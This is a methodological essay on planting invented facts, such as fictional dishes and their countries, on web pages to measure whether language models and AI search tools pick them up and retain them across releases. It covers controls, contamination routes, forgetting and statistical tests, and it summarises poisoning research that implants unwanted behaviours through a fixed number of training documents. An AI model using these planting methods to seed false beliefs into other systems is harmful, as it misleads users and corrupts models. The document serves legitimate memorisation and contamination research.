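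This check misses any search that the developer runs without telling the user. To look for hidden search, a tester can publish pages about ten more invented dishes after the model's release, on the same sites as the others, then wait about a week and ask the model which country each new dish comes from. The model can't have trained on these pages, so if it gets six of the ten countries right, it must be getting them from somewhere other than its training data.

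A low score on the new dishes is weaker evidence that search is off, because DeepSeek and Qwen both had web search in the Fudan experiment and never linked to the articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Switching off the tools also changes what the tester is measuring. The model behind the programming interface may be a different version from the one in the app, so the result applies only to the model the tester questioned.

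Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations. If the planter once used the same account to draft a page about an Argentine pie, the chatbot may draw on that conversation when asked about the pie. Liu and colleagues turned off memory and history wherever the tools allowed it. A new account never used for drafting is safer still, and each question should have its own conversation.

A clean session doesn't prevent search, and it does nothing about conversations that the developer has already used to train a newer model.

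Pretraining can't explain a correct answer if the pages went online after the model's training cutoff. Pages that went online well before the cutoff could have been in the training data, but the other explanations also remain possible. Comparing these dates takes little effort and would have settled the hot-dog case. However, stated cutoffs are imprecise, and developers can change the model behind a product without changing its name.

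A model released before the pages were planted can serve as a control. Suppose the planted pages went online in 2025, and the developer still offers a model from 2024. The tester asks both models about all the dishes through the same interface. The 2024 model should do no better than chance. If it does much better, its answers are coming from search or from a leak. A score at chance would be less informative if only the newer model can use the search tool.

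**Details that only the original contains can help rule out second-hand copies.** They are less useful for ruling out live search, because a search tool can fetch the original page. For example, Search Engine Journal's article about the Fudan experiment includes the name of the Cactus Gravity Protocol and the fact that it's fictional, but not the 94.7% figure. A model's answer that contains only those two details could have come from the article, but if it also includes the 94.7%, that figure must have come from a fuller source.

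That source may not be one of the original posts, because Liu and colleagues list the planted details in an appendix to their paper. The check also misses models that trained on the original but can't recall its details. Even search tools working from the articles often left the details out, so an answer without them is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the original.

Researchers can test for live search by taking the planted pages down and asking the model again. If the correct answers stop, they probably came from search, although a failed search can also keep a model from giving an answer it learned in training.

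If the planted text still appears in answers after the page is deleted, the cause could be a saved copy of the page. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days and kept questioning the tools for another four days. Doubao linked to the deleted articles about the protocol throughout those four days, and several other tools kept linking to deleted articles at a low rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tools were using cached pages or search indexes that hadn't been refreshed. A tester should therefore wait much longer than four days and check web archives for copies.

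Removing the pages is the last check because new crawls can't collect them afterward. A planter who wants to test later releases may therefore prefer to remove the pages for only some of the dishes.

### How copies spread

Even a model running on a disconnected computer may have learned a planted fact from a copy. For example, a model could have learned from the journal article about dark circles that bixonimania is linked to blue light, without training on either preprint. Retraction doesn't solve this, because the article's text is still online and developers may already have it in their archives.

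News about an experiment can spread the planted claim more widely than the planter did. After Germain's success, the Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published a page ranking herself first in a later hot-dog contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as the champion. Germain thinks the main reason was that his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. In a persistence study, coverage like this could make a later model appear to have retained the planted page when it had actually trained on the news.

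Text written by AI can carry a planted claim too. Germain also planted a page on a personal website about invented traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him for Scientific American's podcast, the host searched for them and read out Google's AI-written summary, which named two of the officers, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria Rodriguez of Miami. The magazine then published the transcript, so crawlers can collect the names from a well-known site as well as from the original page.

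Smithsonian magazine's article also quotes what Copilot and Gemini said about bixonimania. The article makes clear that these statements are false, but filters or rewriting models may separate them from that context before another model trains on them.

Copies are also hard to remove. Liu and colleagues could delete their own posts, but not the 13 that the marketing firm had posted. They asked the firm and the sites to delete those 13, and recorded which ones were still reachable. Planters who post the pages themselves therefore have more control over the number of copies.

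### Contamination by the experiment itself

The tester can create copies of the planted text without publishing anything. Liu and colleagues drafted their articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. This was harmless in their study of search tools, but in a study of training, OpenAI would have received the planted details before the pages went online. If the company trained on those conversations, its next model could describe the protocol even if no crawler had found the articles.

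A planter can avoid this by writing the pages with an open model on a private computer. This matters even more for the withheld dishes. If the planter drafts pages about them with a commercial chatbot, their details are no longer fully withheld.

The tester's own questions can cause a similar problem that the controls don't catch. Suppose a model gets 12 of 20 published dishes right and one of 20 withheld ones, as in the earlier example, and the developer trains its next model on the tester's conversations. Those conversations match 12 published dishes with their planted countries, but only one withheld dish. The next model could then do much better on the published dishes than on the withheld ones without having trained on any planted pages. The tester would conclude that the pages had persisted, even though the answers came from the first test.

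A few conversations probably wouldn't be enough to cause this. But a tester who asks about each dish 100 times could produce about 100 correct statements about it, close to the 90 occurrences Wei and colleagues needed to reliably detect a hash in BLOOM. The comparison is rough, since a developer may use only a small part of its conversations or remove near-identical ones. Still, testers should opt out of training on their conversations wherever the settings allow it.

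A tester can reveal the answer even after asking an open question, by replying "No, it's from Argentina" or uploading the answer key to a chatbot for scoring. Testers should leave wrong answers uncorrected and score responses on their own computers.

Publishing results can also create copies. Liu and colleagues' paper includes complete statements about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so the protocol, like the Heritage Pie, is no longer suitable for testing future models. In their travel destination experiment, they replaced the place names with asterisks for ethical reasons. A planter could similarly report early scores without naming the dishes.

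### Planting text so that copies can be recognised

A planter can make copies easier to trace by putting different details on different pages. Suppose there are 200 pages about a pie, and all of them say that it comes from Argentina. The planter divides them into four groups of 50 and adds one more fact to each group:

- the year in which somebody first baked the pie
- the town where this happened
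- the festival at which people eat it
- the occupation of its inventor

As with the country, the planter draws each fact at random from a list of 20. If a newspaper quotes a page from the first group, its article will spread only the country and the year. A later model that reproduces the country and the year but not the town, festival or occupation may have learned about the pie from the newspaper.

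One pie isn't enough to establish this, because the model may have failed to retain the other facts. The pattern would be more convincing if the model reproduced all four facts equally often for dishes that nobody had quoted. Each site should also host pages from all four groups, since otherwise a crawler that skipped a site could produce the same pattern.

Giving every page its own fact would identify the source more precisely, but a model is unlikely to learn a fact that appears on only one page. Sharing each fact across a group of 50 pages is a compromise, though even 50 may be too few for a commercial model to learn it.

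The planter can deal with contamination from the tests by keeping some dishes in reserve. For example, the planter publishes pages about 120 dishes at the same time and randomly divides the dishes into three batches of 40. The tester asks the first release only about the first batch, the second release about the first two, and the third release about all three. The planter needs to divide the withheld dishes in the same way.

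When the second release comes out, nobody has asked a model about the second batch or published results on it since the pages went online. If that release gets 16 dishes right in the first batch but only six in the second, the earlier test or reports about it have probably added copies of the first batch. If the scores are about the same, such contamination can't explain much of the result. Because the planter divided the dishes at random, the tester can compare the first release's score on the first batch with the second release's score on the second batch, without using any dish twice.

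With a reserve, each clean comparison uses only 40 dishes instead of 120, so it can miss a weak signal. The reserve also doesn't stop strangers from copying pages that are online. The planter can search for every dish name each month and record when and where copies appear. These searches will miss paraphrases that don't name the dish and copies behind a login, but they show which dishes have spread, so the tester can analyse those separately.

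## What later training does to planted text

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 12 of 20 dishes described in planted pages, and its successor, made by training the same weights further, gets only two right. The tester has switched off search, so the difference lies in the models. Further training may have erased what the first model learned from the pages, or the successor may retain it but no longer use it in its answers. If the successor does retain it, a third release could get all 12 right again without training on any new pages.

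With an open model, the tester can often tell whether the trace is gone or is present but not expressed. If the model's answers are no better than chance but it still ranks the planted countries higher than chance would explain, the trace is still there. If the rankings are also at chance, the trace is probably gone, although a more sensitive test might still find it.

### Copies, tokens and parameters

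The best measurements of dilution come from *Hubble*, for which Wei and colleagues trained matched pairs of open models. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text in almost the same order, with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. The eight main models cover every combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether text was inserted.

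The researchers randomly assigned each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some small sets used fewer levels), and the items with zero copies were withheld controls. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the items, since stray copies would have made the counts wrong.

The smaller and larger training sets received the same insertions, about 80 million tokens in all, so an item with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller set and once every 2 billion in the larger one. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model's memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies when the training set was larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the training data.

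If that held exactly, and *n*<sub>1</sub> copies were enough among *D*<sub>1</sub> tokens, then a training set of *D*<sub>2</sub> tokens would need:

*n*<sub>2</sub> = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *D*<sub>2</sub>/*D*<sub>1</sub>

The 90 occurrences that made a hash detectable among BLOOM's 340 billion tokens would become about 1,560 among Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion.

However, larger models need fewer copies. The next table gives the AUC for a test that compares a model's loss on inserted items with its loss on items with zero copies. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

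| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The larger model, with eight times the parameters, does about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one does with 64. The first row agrees with the poor results of membership inference on ordinary web text, most of which appears only once or twice in training. The matched 8-billion-parameter model without insertions scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the same items, about what chance should give.

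Training on the inserted biographies also lowered the models' loss on biographies withheld from training, apparently because the models had learned what such biographies look like. Without the withheld biographies, someone comparing the two models would have mistaken this drop in loss for memorization.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Dilution seems to clash with another result from October 2025. In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that implanting an unwanted behaviour during training took about the same number of documents for models of very different sizes. The larger models had trained on much more text, so the documents made up a much smaller share of it.

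Model size explains part of the difference. *Hubble* keeps the model at 8 billion parameters while increasing the training data fivefold. In the other study, the models grew along with their data, and a bigger model learns more from each copy. The 2024 experiments with random strings showed both effects.

The studies also measure different things. An implanted behaviour either appears in response to its cue or doesn't, and once the link is strong enough, strengthening it further changes little. Loss is graded, so it could get worse on the planted documents after more dilution even if the model still showed the behaviour just as reliably. Naming a dish's country is in between, because the dish's name is a rare cue but the model still has to prefer one country to all the others.

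So the results don't contradict each other, and a planter who wants to know whether 90 pages or 1,560 are closer to the mark should look at the size of the model. A flagship model that has grown along with its training data may need few more pages than its predecessor did. A small, cheap model is more likely to suffer from dilution, because developers often train such models on far more data than their size calls for. (*Hubble*'s 1-billion-parameter model got about 22 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power.)

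### Early text fades

Wei and colleagues trained six more models to test whether the timing of insertions matters. Each had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Two models had all their insertions in one half of training, and the other four had them in one quarter. The earlier finding that a model can lose every detectable trace comes from the model with insertions in the first quarter, which was then trained on another 75 billion tokens that contained no copies of the planted text.

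The researchers tested checkpoints of the four quarter models from every 2,000 steps of the 48,000-step training run. For items with 256 copies, memory improved until the model had seen the last copy, then declined. This held for both loss on Wikipedia passages and a test of whether the model preferred the inserted paraphrase over another.

The model with insertions in the last quarter of the run retained more of the planted text than one with insertions spread over the whole run, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was by then close to its lowest. The short time left for forgetting evidently mattered more than the smaller adjustments.

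Developers usually shuffle web pages within a stage of training, so the pages about one dish won't all come at the start. But some developers, including Olmo 3's, train in stages with different data. If a page was in the last stage for one release and only in the first stage for the next, the dish could disappear from the model's answers even though the page was in the training data both times.

### Text that comes back

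A model can reproduce text it seemed to have forgotten. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from Enron's public email archive into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on this text and saved a copy after every tenth of training. For each experiment, they had the models continue 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text, then searched the output for the addresses.

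One saved copy of the model produced some addresses that the next copy did not, but a later copy produced them again. Other addresses first appeared well after the model had trained on them. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

Overlapping text seems to have caused most of the late appearances. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that appeared late, removed the text that shared names with them from the stretch of training just before they appeared, and repeated that stretch. Only ten of the 177 still appeared. In a smaller test on four of the addresses, they replaced the intervening text with fresh text. On average, an address then appeared in 36% of the trials, so most fresh text did not make it appear.

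An address may sometimes appear or disappear without a change in what the model has memorized. If 25,000 snippets are barely enough to bring out an address, a small change in the model could determine whether it appears. A model can also guess an address from a person's name and a common format. The researchers checked that the original models didn't produce the addresses, but testing for addresses in the same format that were withheld from training would have shown how often a model guesses one after further training.

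For a planted dish, the equivalent would be a release that trained on new text about pheasant pies or dishes with similar names. So if a dish's score falls and then recovers, the planter can't assume that a crawler fetched the pages again. Such training could explain the recovery only in releases that continue from the same weights.

### One fact after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on twenty invented facts, one at a time, merging each change into the model's weights before training on the next. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model new questions about the earlier facts.

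One experiment compared two ways of training a model on a series of facts. In the first, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, in two formats. In the second, it trained on 24 different examples for each fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen, while the one trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

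To separate the effect of how a fact is trained from the effect of what follows it, O'Neill and colleagues trained 24 facts in both ways. They followed each with the same ten later facts, again trained in both ways, and measured how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly:

| Training on the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
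|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples helped the model use a fact when it first learned it, but made no clear difference to whether the fact survived. The later training, which a planter can't control, mattered far more. Commercial training is presumably closer to the right-hand column, because it draws on a huge range of text. But each update in the study was a short burst of training on a single fact, and a developer wouldn't train a whole model that way. The repeated statements also changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which may explain part of the gap.

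The study also tracked the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement kept 69% of the log-probability gain from when the model learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact the model had learned later. For example, when asked about Zorvathine, the model might describe a different invention.

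The trace seems to be present but not expressed. However, O'Neill and colleagues measured the increase against the original model, and training on twenty invented facts may make any such statement more probable, as training on the biographies did in *Hubble*. A planter should therefore also track the statements for withheld dishes. The researchers caution that a higher probability doesn't show that anyone could recover the answer. Some of the decline was also general damage to the model, whose accuracy on a set of unrelated tasks had fallen from 81% to 62% after twenty updates with varied examples.

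### Continued pretraining

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, June 2026) studied a more realistic kind of update. It compared Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text, with DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens. Two thirds of those tokens were Danish, and the rest came from Comma's original data. Both models' training data is public, so the researchers could search it for every passage the models wrote.

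Both models received the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from the original data and wrote ten continuations of each. The share of continuations containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data fell from 13.6% to 11.4%. The share that correctly continued the given document hardly changed, at 2.15% before and 1.93% after.

Without a prompt, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish, and only 1.9% of its outputs contained such a long run from the original data. Prompting it with one common English word raised this to 6.5%, compared with 10.9% for Comma. So a tester who looked only at unprompted output would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

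Barmina and colleagues describe the reduction as modest, but it might be larger for planted pages. Much of what the models reproduced was text that occurs many times, such as licences and code. The first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred between 10 and 149 times in the original data, depending on the prompts. The continued training was also short, at 1.5% of Comma's earlier training, and a third of its data came from the old collection. A dish that didn't occur in the new mixture could fade faster, as the early insertions did in *Hubble*.

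### What post-training hides

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg. They gave each model 500 tokens of a book, compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the original, and repeated this throughout the book. Their main score was Jaccard similarity, which is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they contain the same words.

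The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of the nine books and reached 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruction-tuned model scored low on all nine, so testing it alone would have given little sign that it had been trained on any of them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on passages from 43 other books, which gave it practice in continuing a text. After 500 or more passages, its scores for the same five books rose noticeably, to about 0.9 for *Alice*. Scores for the other four books stayed low. Two of those had joined Project Gutenberg only after the model's training cutoff, so they served as a kind of held-out control, and the other two were very obscure. Practice on other books can hardly have taught the model the text of *Alice*, so instruction tuning must have left much of it in place. The scores remained below those of the base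 model, so some of the text may really have been lost.

This result mainly concerns recitation, which Meta's post-training deliberately discourages. Facts may survive better, as they did in Cui and colleagues' smaller experiment with the pie. A famous novel with many copies online also leaves a far stronger trace than a few hundred pages about a dish.

A tester can adapt the method wherever a developer lets customers fine-tune a model. The tester trains the model to answer questions about obscure real dishes, excluding the planted and withheld ones, and then runs the usual test. If its answers improve for the planted dishes but not the withheld ones, the information was already in the model. Ma and colleagues took their technique from earlier work that recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a tester doesn't need access to the weights.

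Developers can also try to remove particular text from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on half of the items that appeared 256 times in their largest model's training data. All three weakened the model's memory of those items, but also of the other half, which it was supposed to keep. If a developer used such a method on ten planted dishes, the scores for the remaining ones might also fall.

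### Training that prevents recitation

Some developers prevent recitation during pretraining. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that a Swiss team trained on 15 trillion tokens using a variant of Goldfish, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. The model reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them, and the method leaves out the same ones each time a passage recurs. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess the missing tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest diverge from the original.

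Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed verbatim recall even for text the model had trained on 128 times, while the model still performed well on other tasks. Such a model's failure to recite a text is therefore very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data.

Other tests should still work, because the model trains normally on the remaining tokens. But if every page about the pie contains the same sentence, the method might leave out "Argentina" every time. Varying the wording would probably limit the omission to some of the pages.

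*Apertus* also collected websites' instructions to AI crawlers in January 2025 and applied them to earlier crawls. If a planter's site allowed AI crawlers in 2023 but blocked them by January 2025, its pages would be missing from the training data even though Common Crawl still had copies. A site owner who blocks AI crawlers partway through a study could therefore end it by accident.

A tester can practise with the synthetic text, models and training code that the team released for research on memorisation.

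### Learning from another model's output

A new release may also learn about the pie from text that an older model wrote. How reliably facts pass from one model to another this way is an open question.

*Hubble* tests one such route. For two extra models, Wei and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrite their invented biographies, and inserted the rewritten versions in place of exact copies. Given the rest of a biography and a list of options for a missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on rewritten versions did better, at least for biographies with many copies. The smaller of the two extra models couldn't produce the details on its own.

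So facts can survive rewriting by another model. But GPT-4.1 mini had each biography in its prompt, and the researchers rejected any version that left out a detail. An older model writing about the pie from memory would make more mistakes.

O'Neill and colleagues tested a second approach, distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was the same model as the student but had the invented fact in its prompt. The student learned to match the teacher's responses without the fact in its own prompt. After training on twenty facts, the student correctly answered 13% to 31% of the questions about earlier ones, depending on the method, compared with 46% for direct training on varied examples.

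This shows that a student can learn facts from a teacher's responses, but the conditions were favourable. Every prompt was about the fact, and the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. If a planted fact, such as a pie's country of origin, could spread the same way, nobody could trace it by searching the text. However, the study dealt with broad traits such as preferences rather than specific invented facts, and the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a fact would pass from one developer's model to another's through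 text that never mentions it.

### From results to likely causes

The table below assumes that search is off and, except where noted, that the withheld dishes score at chance. Rows that mention ranks or saved copies apply only to models that provide token probabilities or intermediate versions. A tester with only a chat window often can't tell a hidden trace from one that is gone.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
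|---|---|---|
| The base model ranks the planted countries high, but the chat version answers at chance | Post-training has hidden the trace | Offer the full list of countries, or fine-tune on unrelated dishes |
| Ranks are above chance in the base model, but it gives few right answers | The trace is weak because the model met too few copies or too much other text | Compare dishes with 20 and 200 pages |
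| An early saved copy of the model shows a signal and the finished one doesn't | The model forgot the text during training | Find out in which stage the pages occurred |
| A later release keeps the dishes with many pages and loses those with few | Dilution, or fewer pages in the new data | Compare the releases' sizes and amounts of training data |
| The model names the right countries but can't recite the pages | Training against recitation, or rewritten copies | Read the developer's report and search for copies |
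| Wrong answers contain details of other planted dishes | Facts learned later are crowding out earlier ones | Compare the loss on planted and withheld statements |
| A signal disappears and returns in a release with the same base model | Changed post-training, or new text that overlaps with the pages | Search for recent text with similar names |
| Planted and withheld dishes improve together | Better guessing, or familiarity with invented dishes in general | Use only the difference between the two groups |
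| Planted dishes and obscure true facts get worse together | Weaker recall in general, or more refusals | Count the refusals and try a list of options |
| Ranks and answers are at chance, while obscure true facts score well | The trace is gone, or the pages were never in the data | Search the training data if it is open |

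## Comparing one release with the next

Suppose release A of a commercial model names the right country for 18 of 40 invented dishes, and release B, a year later, does so for only 12. The planter wants to know whether release B retains less of the planted text, and how the text reached it. The planter can't determine either from the two totals, because they don't show which answers changed or what else changed about the model.

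### One table for every release

The planter can record the whole study in a table with a row for each item and a column for each release. In this made-up example, the planted pages went online in January 2024.

| | Release 0 | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | June 2024 | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| Stated training cutoff | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| Size | Largest in its line | Largest in its line | Largest in its line |
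| Access | API, text only | API, text only | API, text only |
| Relation to predecessor | Unknown | Pretrained afresh | Unknown |
| Published dish 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Published dish 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Withheld dish 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| *(and so on for 120 items)* | | | |
| Published dishes right, out of 40 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Withheld dishes right, out of 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
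| Obscure real items right, out of 40 | 5 | 26 | 25 |

Release 0 has a cutoff before the planting, so it should do no better than chance on the published dishes. The obscure real items are things like village festivals first held in early 2024, so the pages about them are as old as the planted ones.

The tester gives every release the same prompts, but matching the settings is harder. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a model picks its words, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that the same temperature may not produce comparable randomness in different services. The tester can reduce the problem by asking about each dish many times and keeping the most common answer. Recording the length of each answer also helps, since a longer answer has more chances to mention Argentina.

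### Books in four versions of Llama

No published study appears to follow randomised planted text through several commercial releases. The closest evidence comes from real books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open models, including four versions of Meta's Llama.

They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, or about one attempt in a thousand. The table shows how much of each book lies in at least one extractable passage.

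| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 76.1% |
| *The Hobbit* | 19.8% | 15.0% | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| *On Liberty* | 73.1% | 49.7% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| *The Fault in Our Stars* | 7.2% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

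Later versions can reproduce more of a text than earlier ones, even though they train on far more data, but the amount doesn't always rise with each release. Llama 2 could reproduce about a third less of *On Liberty* than Llama 1, and Llama 3 could reproduce more than either. Someone who had tested only the first two versions might have concluded that each new release would reproduce less of the book.

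For most of the 200 books, as for *Sandman Slim*, almost nothing can be extracted from any version of the model. These books are not useful for measuring whether a trace persists, because the test finds so little of their text in the first version.

The books probably keep turning up because Meta reused an archive. All 200 come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Meta named the collection in its report on Llama 1, and court documents confirmed that it trained Llama 2 on it too. Cooper and colleagues infer the same for Llama 3 from Meta's statements and their own results. But famous books also exist in many other copies and quotations, so the study can't show how much each version learned from Books3 itself.

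Nobody withheld a random version of *Ulysses*, so the researchers instead ran the test on four control books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had less than a trillionth of the probability needed to count. A model that hasn't trained on a book is therefore very unlikely to pass this test by luck.

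### Changes that have nothing to do with the planted pages

A model's size can matter much more than its version. Cooper and colleagues could extract 96.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only 2.6% from the 8-billion-parameter model. A tester who compared Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 8B would see a fall from 36.4% to 2.6% and might attribute the drop to forgetting. Comparing releases of similar size is fairer. Developers of closed models often don't disclose size, so a rough substitute is to compare the largest model in one generation with the largest in the next.

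The prompt also affects the score. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. If a tester improves the prompt between two releases, the score can rise sharply with no change in what the models retain. A better prompt is still worth using, but the tester should also run it on the older release.

Refusals can cause a drop in the same way. Release B may answer "I don't know" to a question about a dish where release A would have guessed.

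Withheld dishes correct for changes in guessing, but not for a general change in recall or in willingness to answer, because a model has nothing about them to recall. The obscure real items correct for those general changes. In the example, correct answers fell from 26 to 25 on the real items and from 18 to 12 on the published dishes, so a general loss of recall is a poor explanation for the second drop. If the real items had also dropped by a third, to 17, there would be no reason to think the planted pages had fared worse than other obscure text.

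The real items need to be as old as the planted pages because age affects how many crawls could have included them. Older facts may also have had more time to spread to other sites. Events that happened only once are the best choice because an annual festival gains new pages every year, which an invented dish probably won't.

Different releases often split text into tokens differently, so a tester who can measure loss still can't compare the average loss per token between them. Comparing the planted country's rank among the 20 possible ones is safer, because each ranking covers the same countries and uses only one model's losses. Cooper and colleagues handled a similar problem by aligning their results by character position instead of token position.

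### Is the fall real?

The fall from 18 to 12 could still be luck. Since both releases answered the same questions, the tester can compare them dish by dish:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9 | 9 |
| A wrong | 3 | 19 |

The 28 dishes on which the releases agree, 9 right and 19 wrong, contain no information about which release does better. That leaves nine dishes that B lost and three that it gained. If the two releases were equally good, each of these 12 dishes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, calculates how often 12 tosses would come out at least as uneven as 9 to 3:

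*p* = 2 × [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2) + C(12,3)] / 2<sup>12</sup> = 2 × 299/4,096 ≈ 0.15

A difference this large would occur by luck about 15% of the time, so 40 dishes are too few to establish a fall from 45% to 30%. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a small rise.

Release B clearly carries the planted facts. With 20 possible countries for each dish, the chance of getting 12 or more right by luck is less than one in two million. The only open question is whether release B carries fewer planted facts than release A did.

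The table needs a row for each dish because the totals alone aren't enough to run this test. If B had lost six dishes and gained none, the scores would also have been 18 and 12, but the p-value would have been 0.03.

To find out how many dishes the study would have needed, suppose that the true rates match the example, so that B loses 22.5% of all such dishes and gains 7.5%. The chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level is then:

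- about 31% with 40 dishes
- about 63% with 80 dishes
- about 80% with 115 dishes

At 200 pages per dish, 115 dishes would take 23,000 pages. Reducing the noise usually takes less work than adding dishes. Some losses and gains occur only because a model answers differently each time, and the tester can measure this by asking release A all the questions twice. If the second run loses four dishes and gains four compared with the first, then nine losses and three gains between releases are much weaker evidence of a real change. Asking each question many times and using the most common answer removes some of this variation. In the best case, with a true loss of 15% and no gains, a little over 50 dishes would be enough.

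Comparing scores on two different sets of dishes is less efficient. A planter who keeps some dishes in reserve, to avoid contamination from earlier tests, has to compare A's score on one batch with B's on another. The planter needs more than 160 dishes per batch for an 80% chance of detecting the same fall.

The tester can use token probabilities to compare how each planted country ranks in the two releases. A drop from first place to fourth then counts as a smaller change than a drop to fifteenth, whereas the McNemar test counts both as a lost dish.

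### Taking pages down and adding new ones

Even a clear fall between releases wouldn't show whether the text reached release B through a fresh crawl, an old archive, inherited weights or text written by an older model. To tell these routes apart, the planter has to change something at random and observe the effect.

Suppose that after testing release A, in June 2025, the planter randomly chooses 20 of the 40 dishes and takes down all their pages. In the same week, the planter publishes pages about 40 more dishes. The planter invented all 80 dishes at the start and randomly chose which 40 to hold back.

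The comparison between the kept and the removed dishes uses only release B. Size, refusals and prompts affect both halves alike, so they can't explain a difference between them. The new dishes show whether B's training data includes any web pages from after June 2025.

| Kept dishes in B | Removed dishes in B | New dishes in B | Most likely route | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | At chance | Above chance | A fresh crawl | Whether a small contribution from old data went undetected |
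| Above chance | About the same as the kept ones | At chance | An old archive or inherited weights | Which of the two, unless the developer documents the training |
| Above chance | Above chance, but lower than the kept ones | Above chance | A fresh crawl on top of old data or old weights | How much each contributed |
| Mostly the dishes that A knew, with some of A's mistakes | The same | At chance | Inherited weights or text written by A | Which of the two |
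| At chance | At chance | At chance | None | Whether B failed to learn the dishes or fails to recall them |

Mistakes can help with the fourth row. Suppose the planted pages place a dish in Argentina, but release A always answers Chile. If B also answers Chile, it may have learned this from something A wrote. It may also simply share A's leanings, and the withheld dishes show how often that happens. If A and B give the same wrong answers equally often for published and withheld dishes, shared leanings or inherited weights are enough to explain it. If they agree more often on the published ones, text written by A becomes more plausible, because people are more likely to ask A about dishes they have seen online. (This comparison fails if the developer trained on the tester's own conversations, which cover both groups.)

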